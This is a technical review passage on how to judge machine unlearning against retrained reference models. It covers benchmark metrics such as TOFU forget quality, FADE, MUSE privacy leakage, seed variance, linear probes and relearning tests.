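Few researchers can afford to retrain a large model. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), most studies instead fine-tune a pretrained model on controlled data and then try to remove some of that data. The table ranks other substitutes, from smallest error to largest, for judging data deletion from one particular pretrained model.

| Stand-in | What it gets wrong | Cost |
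|---|---|---|
| A branch from the last checkpoint before the data entered, with the rest of training repeated without the data | Only random variation, if no copies came earlier | The remaining part of the run |
| That checkpoint as it stands, or a clean model from before a corruption | It lacks all later training | Nothing, if someone saved it |
| A smaller model, retrained from scratch | It memorises less and may lack the ability in question | A small fraction of a full run |
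| A different model, with only its fine-tuning repeated, on invented facts | The facts arrive late and have few links to other knowledge | One fine-tuning run |
| The original model's behaviour on inputs it never saw | The original still carries the influence of the forget set | Almost nothing |

If the data came late in training, a branch from the last clean checkpoint is a true retrained model. For documents that entered in the last tenth of training, the branch takes a tenth of the compute of a full run. Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for continuing to train two families of open models, OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, on altered data. If the documents are scattered through the whole corpus, a branch saves no compute, because the last clean checkpoint is the untrained network.

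Using the checkpoint from before the unwanted data without changes works best when the model had no other training afterwards. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2025) created this situation with a clean Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, which gave correct answers on 65 percent of 1,051 facts about 50 real entities. The researchers corrupted the model by training it on 3,000 passages containing false statements about those entities, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela. They then applied removal methods and compared the result with the clean model.

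Comparison with the clean model revealed differences between methods that had scored similarly on earlier benchmarks, which measured only forgetting and general performance. Gradient ascent and a related method based on KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are) stopped the model from giving the false answers but did not restore the true ones. Negative preference optimisation, which treats the unwanted answers as the worse half of a preference pair, restored the true answers in most cases.

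The clean model is still an imperfect reference because it had no extra training, while the corrupted one trained on thousands of passages written by GPT-4. Some of the difference between them could come from that training rather than from the falsehoods. The experiment may also make recovery look easier than it is in practice. Rezaei and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for both the corruption and the removal, so that the two steps changed the same parameters. False statements learned during pretraining would not be confined to a small set of weights. In the same experiment, passages containing only false facts hardly changed the model's answers, but mixing in correct facts about unrelated subjects made the corruption more effective and harder to remove.

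A smaller retrained model learns through pretraining, as the full-size one would, but it learns less. When a text appeared the same number of times in the training data, Hubble's 8-billion-parameter models memorised more of it than its 1-billion-parameter models. The larger models also showed a slight difference between popular and unpopular books, while the smaller ones showed none. The smaller models lack some abilities altogether. On MMLU, a four-option test of academic and professional knowledge, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens scored 25.7 percent, about the same as guessing, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.9 percent. Because the smaller model already scores near chance, retraining it without biology texts could not show what those texts contribute to MMLU scores.

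The problem is easier when the data to be removed was used only in fine-tuning, because repeating the fine-tuning without that data gives an exact reference. TOFU's data describes fictitious authors, so pretraining can't have taught the model about them. The usual procedure with TOFU, which *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) follows, is to fine-tune the same pretrained model on the retain set alone, with the settings used for the original model.

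*PEBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Its dataset has 8,000 generated pictures, showing each of 200 invented people in 40 scenes. The reference, called the "goal model", trains on everything except the forget set, which by default is 20 of the people or 5 of the scenes. This reference is sound for the people, whom no earlier training data could have included. It is less clearly sound for the scenes, because a model pretrained on ordinary photographs can probably describe many kinds of event already. The goal model may therefore do well on scenes that the treated model is supposed to forget. With the same number of passes, the goal model also trains on 10 or 12.5 percent fewer images, so the question of whether to drop or replace data applies here too, on a smaller scale.

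These benchmarks also differ from pretraining in timing, because the method removes facts immediately after the model learns them. In all five models that Yu and colleagues tested, gradient ascent worked most slowly on the material the model had learned last. A method's speed on TOFU may therefore be a poor predictor of its speed on something the model learned early in pretraining.

The substitute that needs the least compute is the original model's behaviour on data it wasn't trained on. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* uses this for image classifiers. For each batch of images to forget, the method picks unseen images with the same mix of classes, averages the original model's predictions on them, and trains the model to give that average on every image in the batch. A second term in the training objective maintains accuracy on the retain set. When the forget set was a random selection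 of images, the original model and a retrained one produced similar targets, so using the original as a proxy did little harm.

But this average can't serve as a reference for individual images. If a batch contains equal numbers from ten classes, the average is close to 10 percent for each class, while a retrained model would be confident about most of the images. The proxy also depends on the forget set having little effect on the model's outputs for unseen inputs. If the forget set taught the model a general skill, such as the unauthorised mathematical reasoning in Yoon and colleagues' example, the original model shows that skill on unseen problems too, so the comparison would not detect it.

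### Public pairs of models

Researchers who can't train their own pair can use an existing one. Hubble's main release has eight models, with a standard and a perturbed version for each combination of size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters) and training data (100 billion or 500 billion tokens). Bordt and Pawelczyk's 1.5-billion-parameter model pairs with the public OLMo-2-1B. It follows OLMo-2-1B's learning-rate schedule for the first 90,000 of its 100,000 steps. The finished OLMo-2-1B trained on far more tokens, so a fair comparison uses the public run at the same point in training.

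Wei and colleagues used their largest pair to test three removal methods, including RMU. With each method, they tried to remove half of the texts that had appeared 256 times and keep the other half. The target was a model that scored like the standard model on the removed texts and like the perturbed model on everything else. No method achieved this. All three moved the model's scores toward the standard model's on everything, so it also got worse on the texts it should have kept.

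That target is slightly wrong for data deletion, because the standard model was trained on none of the inserted text. A model retrained without the half to be removed would still have seen many other biographies from the same template. Wei and colleagues found that the perturbed models gave higher probabilities than the standard ones even to biographies that had never appeared in training, apparently because they had learned the style. The retrained model would probably do the same for the removed biographies, so a treated model that matched the standard one would have forgotten too much.

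The perturbed model's scores on biographies that never appeared are a better reference here. This is the last entry in the table, the original model's behaviour on unseen inputs, but random assignment makes it much stronger. Because the included biographies were chosen at random, a model that never trained on the removed ones should score similarly on them and on the unseen ones. The removed biographies may still have helped to teach the template, which leaves a small error.

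### When a result carries over to a large model

A stand-in is a better guide when its data entered training in the same way as the original data and made up a similar share of the total. For rare text, that share can be impossible to reproduce. Ten copies of a document in 15 trillion tokens are equivalent to less than a tenth of a copy in 100 billion, but an experiment with 100 billion tokens has to include at least one full copy. It will therefore tend to overstate how well a model of the same size trained on all 15 trillion tokens memorizes the document.

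Running the experiment at several sizes helps because a single small pair of models gives no evidence that the gap between the original and retrained models will appear in a larger model. If the gap keeps its direction and changes steadily with size, there is some reason to expect it in a larger model. Bordt and Pawelczyk, for example, trained models with 179 million, 546 million, 1.5 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on the same altered data.

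The ranking of removal methods is more likely to carry over to a larger model than any particular score, but the ranking can change too. Lee and colleagues' method clearly beat its rivals on small models they had pretrained themselves, but on Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, some rivals offered a similar trade-off. They suspect they trained the larger model too little, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as its original pretraining.

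## Test whether data deletion matches the retrained model

If a retrained model is available, an evaluator can give it and the treated model the same inputs and measure how much their outputs differ. Data deletion has succeeded if the treated model is about as close to the retrained model as a second retrained model would be. The conclusion depends on which outputs the evaluator compares and whether they count a score below the retrained model's as a success.

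### TOFU's forget quality

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure called forget quality for its benchmark of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers. The evaluator calculates forget quality in four steps.

1. For each question in the forget set, GPT-4 paraphrases the correct answer and writes five wrong answers in the same form. If the author writes historical fiction, a wrong answer might say romance.
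2. The evaluator looks up the probability the model gives each answer, adjusts it for length, and divides the average for the wrong answers by the figure for the paraphrased correct one. The result is the truth ratio:

   R = mean of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(paraphrased answer | question)^(1/length)

3. Doing this for every question, with both the treated and the retrained model, gives two sets of truth ratios.
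4. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two sets. For each model, it works out what share of the ratios fall at or below each value, and then finds the largest gap between the two curves. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution.

If the wrong answers average a probability of 0.1 and the paraphrased correct answer gets 0.4, the truth ratio is 0.25, and the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. A model that was never trained on text about the author has less information for telling the correct answer from the wrong ones, so its ratios tend to be higher. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

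The p-value is the forget quality. Many researchers report its base-10 logarithm, so 0 is a perfect score and lower numbers are worse. When Maini and colleagues compared a model trained on all the authors with one trained on 90 percent of them, the p-value on the other 10 percent was 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, or about −18.6 on the log scale.

A p-value is a poor measure of distance because it also depends on the number of questions. TOFU's smallest forget set, 1 percent of the data, has 40 questions. With 40 ratios from each model, an exact test can't give a score below about −22.7, even if the two sets of ratios don't overlap at all. With the 400 questions in the 10 percent forget set, the score could fall below −200. Scores therefore can't be compared across forget sets of different sizes, and a small set makes the test easier to pass.

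A high p-value also shows only that the test found no difference in truth ratios. Maini and colleagues got a p-value of 0.90 when they compared Llama-2-7B with Phi, a much smaller model, after training and testing both on the same authors. They wanted a test of training data to behave this way, but it means models can pass while differing in many other ways.

### A better score from a model that still recites the answers

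Cho and colleagues applied gradient ascent to 1 percent of TOFU in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Forget quality, calculated on paraphrased answers, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the treated model still reproduced answers from the forget set. For example, its answer to a question about one author's parents repeated word for word that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. When Cho and colleagues recalculated the score using the original answers, it fell to −31.05. The treated model assigned the paraphrases roughly the same probabilities as the retrained model did, but it still assigned very high probabilities to the original answers.

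A score of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 100,000, so an evaluator using the usual threshold of 0.05 would still have failed this model. The improvement is not evidence of partial deletion. The direction of the change is more informative than its size. The score of −31.05 is lower than an exact test on 40 questions can produce, so Cho and colleagues must have pooled more data or calculated it differently.

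New methods still rely on this measure. *TULIP* (2026), for example, uses it to score deletion on TOFU and on a dataset of invented contracts. An evaluator who uses it should also calculate it with the original answers and read a sample of what the model writes.

### Comparing the answers each model would give

Cho and colleagues propose a measure called FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence), which doesn't need a fixed list of answers. For a given question, let p_r(x) be the probability that the retrained model gives answer x, and p_u(x) the probability that the treated model gives it. Then

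FADE = E over x from the retrained model [log(p_r(x) / p_u(x))] + E over x from the treated model [log(p_u(x) / p_r(x))]

where E means the average over sampled answers. In practice, the evaluator samples 100 answers per question from each model and calculates how probable each answer is under both. The first term is large if the treated model would almost never give the retrained model's answers. The second is large if the treated model gives answers that the retrained model almost never would, such as a recited fact from the forget set. FADE is zero when the two models have identical distributions, and it has no upper limit.

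Cho and colleagues tested five removal methods on TOFU, and none brought the treated model nearly as close to the retrained model as retrained models with different seeds are to each other. Gradient ascent and a variant that also trains on the retain set moved the model further from the retrained one as removal went on, as measured by rising FADE. A third method, based on an inverted hinge loss, had nearly perfect forget quality on the 10 percent forget set, but its FADE still showed a large distance from the retrained model.

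One question was about the profession of an invented author's father. A retrained model gave "a professional videographer" a probability of about 30 percent, while two others retrained with different seeds gave it about 6 percent and 0.2 percent. All three probabilities were plausible for a model without that information. After direct preference optimisation, the probability of that answer was below one in a million, and one of the treated model's most likely replies was that its understanding didn't cover the subject. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "narratives".

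FADE does not distinguish between a model that leaks deleted data and one that is broken. The model that repeats "narratives" reveals none of the deleted answers, yet it can be further from the retrained model than the original model, which can still give those answers. A greater distance after deletion therefore means that deletion failed, but not that the model discloses more. The evaluator has to check separately for the deleted answers to tell which kind of failure occurred.

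### Images in a style the model never saw

The same problem arises when image generators are supposed to forget an artist's style. A common test uses a classifier to check whether the treated model's pictures still look like the artist's work. Cho and colleagues compared this test with FADE, using versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures in 50 styles. These are their results for Van Gogh:

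| Model | Pictures not classified as Van Gogh | FADE from a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 108.2 |
| Second retrained model | 99% | 1.9 |
| Treated with EDiff | 98% | 327.8 |
| Treated with ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
| Treated with SalUn | 26% | 216.9 |
| Treated with SHS | 88% | 149.2 |

Asked for a Van Gogh, the retrained models produced pictures in a consistent but wrong style, often with browns and blues and a wavy background. The style was much the same across models with different seeds. EDiff and ESD scored almost perfectly on the classifier test, but their pictures had no particular style. Anyone who noticed that a model became bland only when asked for Van Gogh could guess what its developer had removed.

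This comparison has two weaknesses. First, diffusion models don't provide exact probabilities, so Cho and colleagues estimated FADE from how well each model removes noise from a picture. Second, their retrained models lacked Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh, whereas each treated model had only one style removed. This mismatch might explain part of the original model's distance, but it doesn't explain why all four treatments increased that distance.

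### Scores below the retrained model's

In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) deleted half the images of one class from an image classifier's training data. A model retrained on the remaining data still labelled 90.5 percent of the deleted images correctly, because it had learned the class from the other half. A model treated with gradient ascent labelled only 38.6 percent correctly. Data deletion should match the retrained model, so this gap of more than 50 points is a large over-removal, an error that Zhao and colleagues call "overforgetting". A test that treated lower accuracy as better would wrongly rank gradient ascent above retraining.

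In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) give comparable figures for language models. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on BBC news articles published after the model's release, then tried to delete some of the articles from the model. Their verbatim score measures how closely the model's continuation of an article matches the real text, and their knowledge score measures how closely its answers to questions match the correct answers.

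| Model | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8% |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1% |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | −96.1% |

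The retrained model never saw the deleted articles, but its verbatim score is still 20.8 because any sensible continuation of a news story will share some words with the real one. A model treated with plain gradient ascent scores zero on both forget-set measures, which is perfect by MUSE's standard but 20.8 and 33.1 points below the retrained model. It has also lost everything it should have kept. An evaluator can avoid rewarding this by reporting the treated model's score minus the retrained model's and treating a gap in either direction as an error.

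Some papers use "over-unlearning" for a different problem. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) uses it to mean damage to the model's predictions on retained data that resemble the forget set, measured against the original model. A treated model could have either problem without the other.

### Membership inference compared with retraining

The last column of the table comes from a membership inference attack called Min-K% Prob, which scores a text by its least probable tokens. Training on a text tends to make even these tokens more probable, so a text with no very improbable tokens is more likely to have been in the training data.

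Lee and colleagues ran the attack on the deleted articles and on similar articles the model had never seen. They summarised its success as an AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen deleted article above a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. An AUC near 0 is as revealing as one near 1, because the attacker can reverse the ranking. The original model had an AUC close to 0 and the retrained model 0.47. They then calculated

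privacy leakage = (AUC of treated model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

and accepted anything between −5 and 5 percent. Negative numbers mean that the deleted articles still look familiar to the model, and positive ones that they look abnormally unfamiliar. (The published results label one method's score of 109.6 percent as under-removal, but by this formula it is over-removal.)

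Gradient ascent with training on the retain set scored 108.1 percent, which implies an AUC of about 0.98. The version with a penalty scored −96.1 percent, which implies an AUC of about 0.02. In both cases an attacker could pick out the deleted articles almost perfectly. Plain gradient ascent scored 5.2 percent and narrowly failed, presumably because it had damaged the model so badly that all articles looked alike. A good privacy score is therefore evidence of success only if the model still works.

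Comparing with the retrained model also keeps evaluators from wrongly concluding that a removal method failed. If the deleted and unseen texts differ in date or style, an attack can tell them apart even in a model trained on neither. An evaluator who expected the attack to score exactly 0.5 would mistake this for leakage. Evaluators should use the same attack, texts and settings on both models, especially since *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* finds that published success rates are hard to compare because researchers have tested new attacks under different conditions.

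Over-removal can reveal deleted data even to someone who sees only the treated model. *LoTUS* (2025) discusses a classifier that confidently labels a deleted picture of a cat as an aeroplane, which makes the picture stand out. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) identifies templated refusals and sudden jumps in perplexity (how improbable a text is under the model) as similar clues in language models. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house drew attention to it.

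Matching the retrained model doesn't protect deleted data from someone who has a copy of the model from before the deletion. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) built models for which a deletion that takes little compute gives exactly the same result as retraining. By comparing the models before and after deletion, they could still identify the deleted records with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.98. A developer who has already released the original weights can't fix this with a better removal method.

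### How much retrained models differ from one another

Retrained models vary with the seed, so zero is an unrealistic target for most distances. The evaluator should first measure the distance between models retrained with different seeds and use it as the noise floor. In the Van Gogh example, the noise floor was 1.9, so a treated model at 2 would have passed, and one at 149 clearly failed. Cho and colleagues estimated their noise floor from three seeds, which is enough for gaps this large but not for close cases.

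To see how much the results of a removal method depend on the original model, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers with 75 different seeds and ran each removal method ten times on each. Researchers often start from one original model and repeat only the removal. If they train I original models and run the removal J times on each, the variance of the average score is

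(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

where σ²_train is the variance due to the original model's seed, and σ²_unlearn the variance due to the removal's. Increasing J reduces only the second term.

For the removal method UNSIR, the variance in forget-set accuracy averaged 38.6 between original models and 22.9 between removal runs on the same model. Averaging ten removal runs on one original model would therefore give a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, while averaging one run on each of ten original models would reduce it to 2.5. Selective Synaptic Dampening is deterministic, so repeating it on the same model gives identical results, which can look like perfect reliability. But its forget-set accuracy had a standard deviation of about 21 points across original models in Lanyon and colleagues' corrected version of the code.

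They also found that treated models usually varied more than retrained ones. The noise floor therefore shows how close a treated model needs to be to a retrained one, but using it to choose the number of runs would give too few to judge a method. *SUPREME* (2026) reports similarly large variation over ten seeds. With one method, the gap in forget-set accuracy between treated and retrained models averaged −48.9 points, with a standard deviation of 34.0, although part of that variation came from drawing a new forget set each time.

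The variation can also grow during removal. Yu and colleagues repeated one of their language-model experiments with four seeds and found that the results stayed close together for the first few steps of gradient ascent, then steadily spread out. An evaluator who measures variation before removal, or after a mild version of it, may set the error bars too narrow.

### Tests with many retrained models

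With enough models, an evaluator can estimate the ε in the formal definition of data deletion. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues estimated it in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) for a competition in which nearly 1,200 teams tried to delete people's photographs from a model that predicts age from faces. The organisers trained many original models and many retrained ones, and applied each team's method to every original model.

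For each deleted photograph, they recorded the confidence of every treated and every retrained model in the correct answer. They then looked for a rule that separated the two groups, such as "above this threshold, the model is a treated one". If FPR and FNR are the rule's two error rates, the estimate is

ε = max{log((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR), log((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR)}

With δ = 0, a rule that is wrong half the time in each direction gives ε = 0, and one that is wrong 10 percent of the time gives log 9, or about 2.2. The organisers tried many rules and kept the largest ε, since resisting a weak attack is only weak evidence that a method works. They included two-threshold rules because the confidence of models treated with some methods was unusually tightly clustered, which a single threshold could miss.

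They calculated ε separately for each photograph because two methods with the same overall figure can behave very differently on individual examples. The final score also fell if the treated model was less accurate than the retrained one on retained or new photographs, so a method couldn't score well by damaging the model. The result is only a lower bound on the true ε, because a better attack might distinguish the models more accurately. It also depends on the number of models, since with 100 in each group the evaluator can't measure error rates in steps smaller than 1 percent.

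KLoM (KL Divergence of Margins) uses the same kind of data without an attack. As *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) defines it, the evaluator takes 100 treated and 100 retrained models and calculates each one's margin on an example. The margin is how strongly the model favours the correct class over the others. The evaluator sorts each group's margins into 20 bins and calculates the KL divergence between the two histograms. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) reports the 95th percentile of these scores across examples, so a good average can't hide a few badly handled ones. The choice of examples also matters. In the same paper, the untreated original model was close to the retrained models on validation data but very far from them on the forget set.

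*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses a version that needs less compute, with 10 original models and 30 retrained ones for each forget set, and only 10 bins. The 10 treated models average one per bin, so small differences in this version are unreliable.

Maini and colleagues rejected the competition's approach for language models because it required more than 500 models. Pretraining that many is still impractical, but fine-tuning that many is sometimes feasible. Lanyon and colleagues needed about ten minutes to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, so retraining 100 models would take about 17 hours on the same hardware.

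### Slightly altered inputs

A treated model can match the retrained one on the deleted examples but not on slightly different ones. Hsu and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to each deleted image 100 times. They counted the noisy copies each model classified correctly and divided the treated model's count by the retrained model's. The target ratio is 1. A higher ratio suggests that the treated model still retains information about the image, and a lower one indicates that the treatment removed too much.

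More than 7 percent of the deleted CIFAR-10 images showed this leftover knowledge with noise too small to notice. In a smaller experiment, one removal method came within an average of 3.2 points of the retrained model on four standard measures, but its ratio stayed above 1. Gradient ascent and Selective Synaptic Dampening had ratios below 1 even without noise.

Hsu and colleagues consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable than one above 1, and they designed their removal method to push the ratio down without a lower limit. That makes sense if the only concern is leaked information, but not if the claim is data deletion. The model produced by their method labelled 85.4 percent of the deleted CIFAR-10 images correctly, about 5 points fewer than the retrained model. The average ratio can also be close to 1 when some images have ratios well above 1 and others well below, so the evaluator should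 look at the whole distribution. The evaluator should also calculate the same ratio between two retrained models.

### Internal representations

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for ordinary networks trained by gradient descent, no test of outputs can show that the data are gone. In an image classifier, for example, the earlier layers turn an image into features, and the last layer turns those features into a label. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that changing only the last layer could make a model fail on a class it was meant to forget while keeping its accuracy on the others, even though the features did not change.

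They removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 by training the model on random labels for it. To look for what remained, they trained a linear probe, a simple new last layer, on the treated model's features, which changes the model much less than a relearning test does. The treated model's own accuracy on the removed class was zero, but the probe correctly classified 92.5 percent of the images in that class, compared with 94.0 percent when using the original model's features.

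Most of that accuracy is not evidence of failed deletion, because a probe on a model retrained without the class got 77.4 percent. Features learned from other animals and vehicles are evidently good enough to separate a new class once the probe has labelled examples of it. The 15-point difference between the treated and retrained models is the sign of a problem. With another method, NegGrad+, the probe scored 67.1 percent, about 10 points too low to match the retrained model.

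The same random-label method gives the opposite result on CIFAR-100. After one class was removed, the probe scored 79.0 percent on the treated model, 75.0 on the original and 85.2 on the retrained one. The treated model seems to have lost nothing compared with the original, but it scores below the retrained model. Linear probes can therefore mislead in either direction if the evaluator aims for a score of zero or compares only with the original model.

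## Test whether removed knowledge returns faster than it is first learned

A treated model can match a retrained one on every input the evaluator tries and still contain the knowledge that was supposed to be removed. A relearning test, which fine-tunes the model on the removed material, can reveal that knowledge. But fine-tuning on virology papers teaches virology to any model, even one that has never encountered it. If a treated model answers 60 percent of virology questions correctly after the test, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned the subject from the papers.

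To test whether any of the removed knowledge remains, the evaluator has to give the same fine-tuning to the treated model and to a model that never had the knowledge. If the treated model improves faster, that is evidence that something was left over. Both models need the same data, number of steps and choice of learning rates. The evaluator should compare their scores throughout the test, because with enough training both models will learn the material and their final scores will be similar.

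The claim being tested determines which never-exposed model to use. For a claim of data deletion, it is a model retrained without the listed documents. That model may already answer most of the questions correctly, which leaves little for it or the unlearned model to learn, so a relearning test can't show much.

### Models with the same outputs can relearn at different speeds

Lee and colleagues ran this comparison on the small models they had pretrained with and without Korean, or with and without multiplication and division. The language models had 100 million parameters and the arithmetic models about 300 million. To see what would happen if a removal method worked perfectly, judged by outputs alone, they trained the original model to reproduce the output probabilities of the model that never had the ability, which they call the oracle. This training, known as distillation, used both the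 forget and the retain data, and by the end the KL divergence between the two models' outputs was close to zero. They also distilled the oracle into a randomly initialised network with the same architecture.

They then fine-tuned all three models on the forget domain for 500 steps. In the language experiment, this was about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1 percent of the billion used to pretrain the original model. They repeated the test at ten learning rates and, at each point in training, reported the result from the rate that restored the most ability.

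The original model that had learned to match the oracle regained Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the oracle learned them. The randomly initialised network learned them about as fast as the oracle. This held at every learning rate.

The original model's head start probably didn't come from the small remaining differences between its outputs and the oracle's, because the randomly initialised network also matched the oracle imperfectly and had no head start. The main difference between the two networks was their starting weights, so the original model must have kept much of what supported Korean or multiplication, even though its outputs no longer showed it.

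Equal outputs therefore don't show that two models have the same weights, or even that they will respond alike to further training. Image classifiers can also match a retrained model's outputs without matching its features. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) measured this difference in features.

After Selective Synaptic Dampening, one classifier got every image in the removed class wrong and still labelled 97.4 percent of the others correctly. But its features for the removed class were hardly any closer to those of retrained models than before treatment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity rose from 0.58 to 0.60, while retrained models had a similarity of 0.80 to one another. In relearning tests, some treated models recovered the class in fewer passes through the data than retrained models needed.

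The formal definition of data deletion covers every property a model can have, including "learns Korean within 50 steps". The model that Lee and colleagues trained to match the oracle would not meet that definition, even though comparing outputs, as FADE does, would reveal almost no problems. This failure matters most when a developer releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model.

### Distilling a suppressed model into new weights

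The result also suggests a removal method. Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary removal method, then distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialised network. The new network relearned the ability much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle.

How well distillation worked depended on the suppressed model. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left accuracy at 62 percent on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on multiplication and division. With MaxEnt, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on forget data, accuracy was 80 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. Distillation made both models more resistant to relearning, but the RMU model gained less.

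Training a new network from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which only partly destroys the old weights. If θ is the weights of the suppressed model and N is random noise, the new network starts from

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where α sets how much of the old weights to discard and β sets the size of the noise. They then distil the suppressed model into this damaged copy. Training stops when the copy regains 95 percent of the suppressed model's performance on the abilities to keep, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

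They measured how well UNDO resists relearning by placing it between two reference models:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

Here P is performance on the forget domain after relearning, and "filtered" is the oracle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that relearning brings the suppressed model to 80 percent, the oracle to 30 percent and the UNDO model to 40 percent. UNDO's robustness is then (40 − 80) / (30 − 80), or 80 percent. This robustness figure is more informative than the UNDO model's score alone because it accounts for what the fine-tuning would teach a model with no previous exposure to the domain.

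Increasing α raised both robustness and the amount of training needed to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of the oracle with 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, while filtering requires labels for all of it.

The compute figure counts only training steps. Each distillation step also requires running the suppressed model to get its outputs, which by a common rule of thumb adds about a third to the compute, so the true saving is probably smaller. The saving would be larger for a developer who already plans to distil the model into a cheaper one, because they would do most of the work anyway.

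Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on the hazardous subjects in WMDP, using Gemma-2-2B, and it again slowed relearning. They had no copy of Gemma pretrained without the hazardous material, so they could compare UNDO only with other removal methods and couldn't say how close it came to a model that had never had the knowledge.

### Using relearning to judge a metric

An evaluator who can't run a relearning test on every model needs an ordinary metric that distinguishes suppression from removal. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) proposes two requirements for such a metric. Faithfulness means that models with the knowledge should score higher than models without it. Robustness means that when a low score suggests the knowledge is gone, the score shouldn't rise unusually fast once someone modifies the model.

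The faithfulness test used 60 copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on TOFU's fictitious authors. Half the copies trained on the facts in the forget set, presented as the original answers, paraphrases or biographies. The other half trained without those facts, and some trained on wrong answers or biographies of celebrities instead. These substitutes prevent a metric from scoring well just by detecting that a model has trained on biographies. Faithfulness is the metric's AUC for telling the two halves apart.

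To test robustness, Dorna and colleagues started with about 400 models treated with eight removal methods. For each metric, they kept the models that appeared to have lost the knowledge and had lost no more than 20 percent of their general usefulness. They fine-tuned these for one pass through the forget set, did the same to models retrained without it, and calculated

r = (retrained model's score after − before) / (treated model's score after − before)

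R = min(r, 1)

If the retrained model's score rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the treated model's from 0.2 to 0.6, then R is 0.5. The treated model gained twice as much from the same fine-tuning, which suggests that its low initial score was misleading.

They also tested quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. This adds no information about the forget set, so if a model's score rises afterwards, the knowledge was probably there all along. The measure is the score before quantisation divided by the score after, again with a maximum of 1. (The published definitions swap the labels "before" and "after", which would penalise a fall instead of a rise.)

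| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to relearning | Robustness to quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Min-K% membership inference | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

ROUGE measures the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one. Extraction strength, which had the best overall score of the 12 metrics in the study, measures how little of the correct answer the evaluator has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. The truth ratio best separated models with the knowledge from models without it, but its relearning score of 0.43 means roughly that retrained models gained less than half as much as treated models that had passed. TOFU's forget quality uses a different version of the truth ratio, so it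 may have the same weakness.

Because R can't exceed 1, a treated model that relearns more slowly than the retrained one still scores 1. That is reasonable if the aim is to make dangerous knowledge hard to recover. For data deletion, unusually slow relearning is also a departure from the retrained model, so an evaluator should report r without the limit.

### Relearning from text that lacks the answers

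Another way to separate relearning from learning is to fine-tune the treated model on related text that doesn't contain the answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with TOFU in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They used gradient ascent to remove knowledge of ten authors from Phi-1.5, a small model, then fine-tuned it on text that left out one book by each author. After mild removal, the fine-tuned model named the omitted books more than 70 percent of the time. The rate was lower after more thorough removal.

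To check whether the fine-tuning text revealed the titles, they used the same text to fine-tune a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never trained on TOFU. This copy named none of the books before or after fine-tuning, so the treated model must have been drawing on its earlier training.

Hu and colleagues ran the same check with passages from a Harry Potter novel. They trained a Llama model to memorise an excerpt, removed the excerpt with gradient ascent, and then fine-tuned the model on general facts about the characters. On a ROUGE scale from 0 to 1, the model's completions of 15 passages scored 0.84 before removal, 0.19 after removal and 0.78 after fine-tuning. A Llama model that had never memorised the excerpt scored 0.14 before and after fine-tuning on the same facts.

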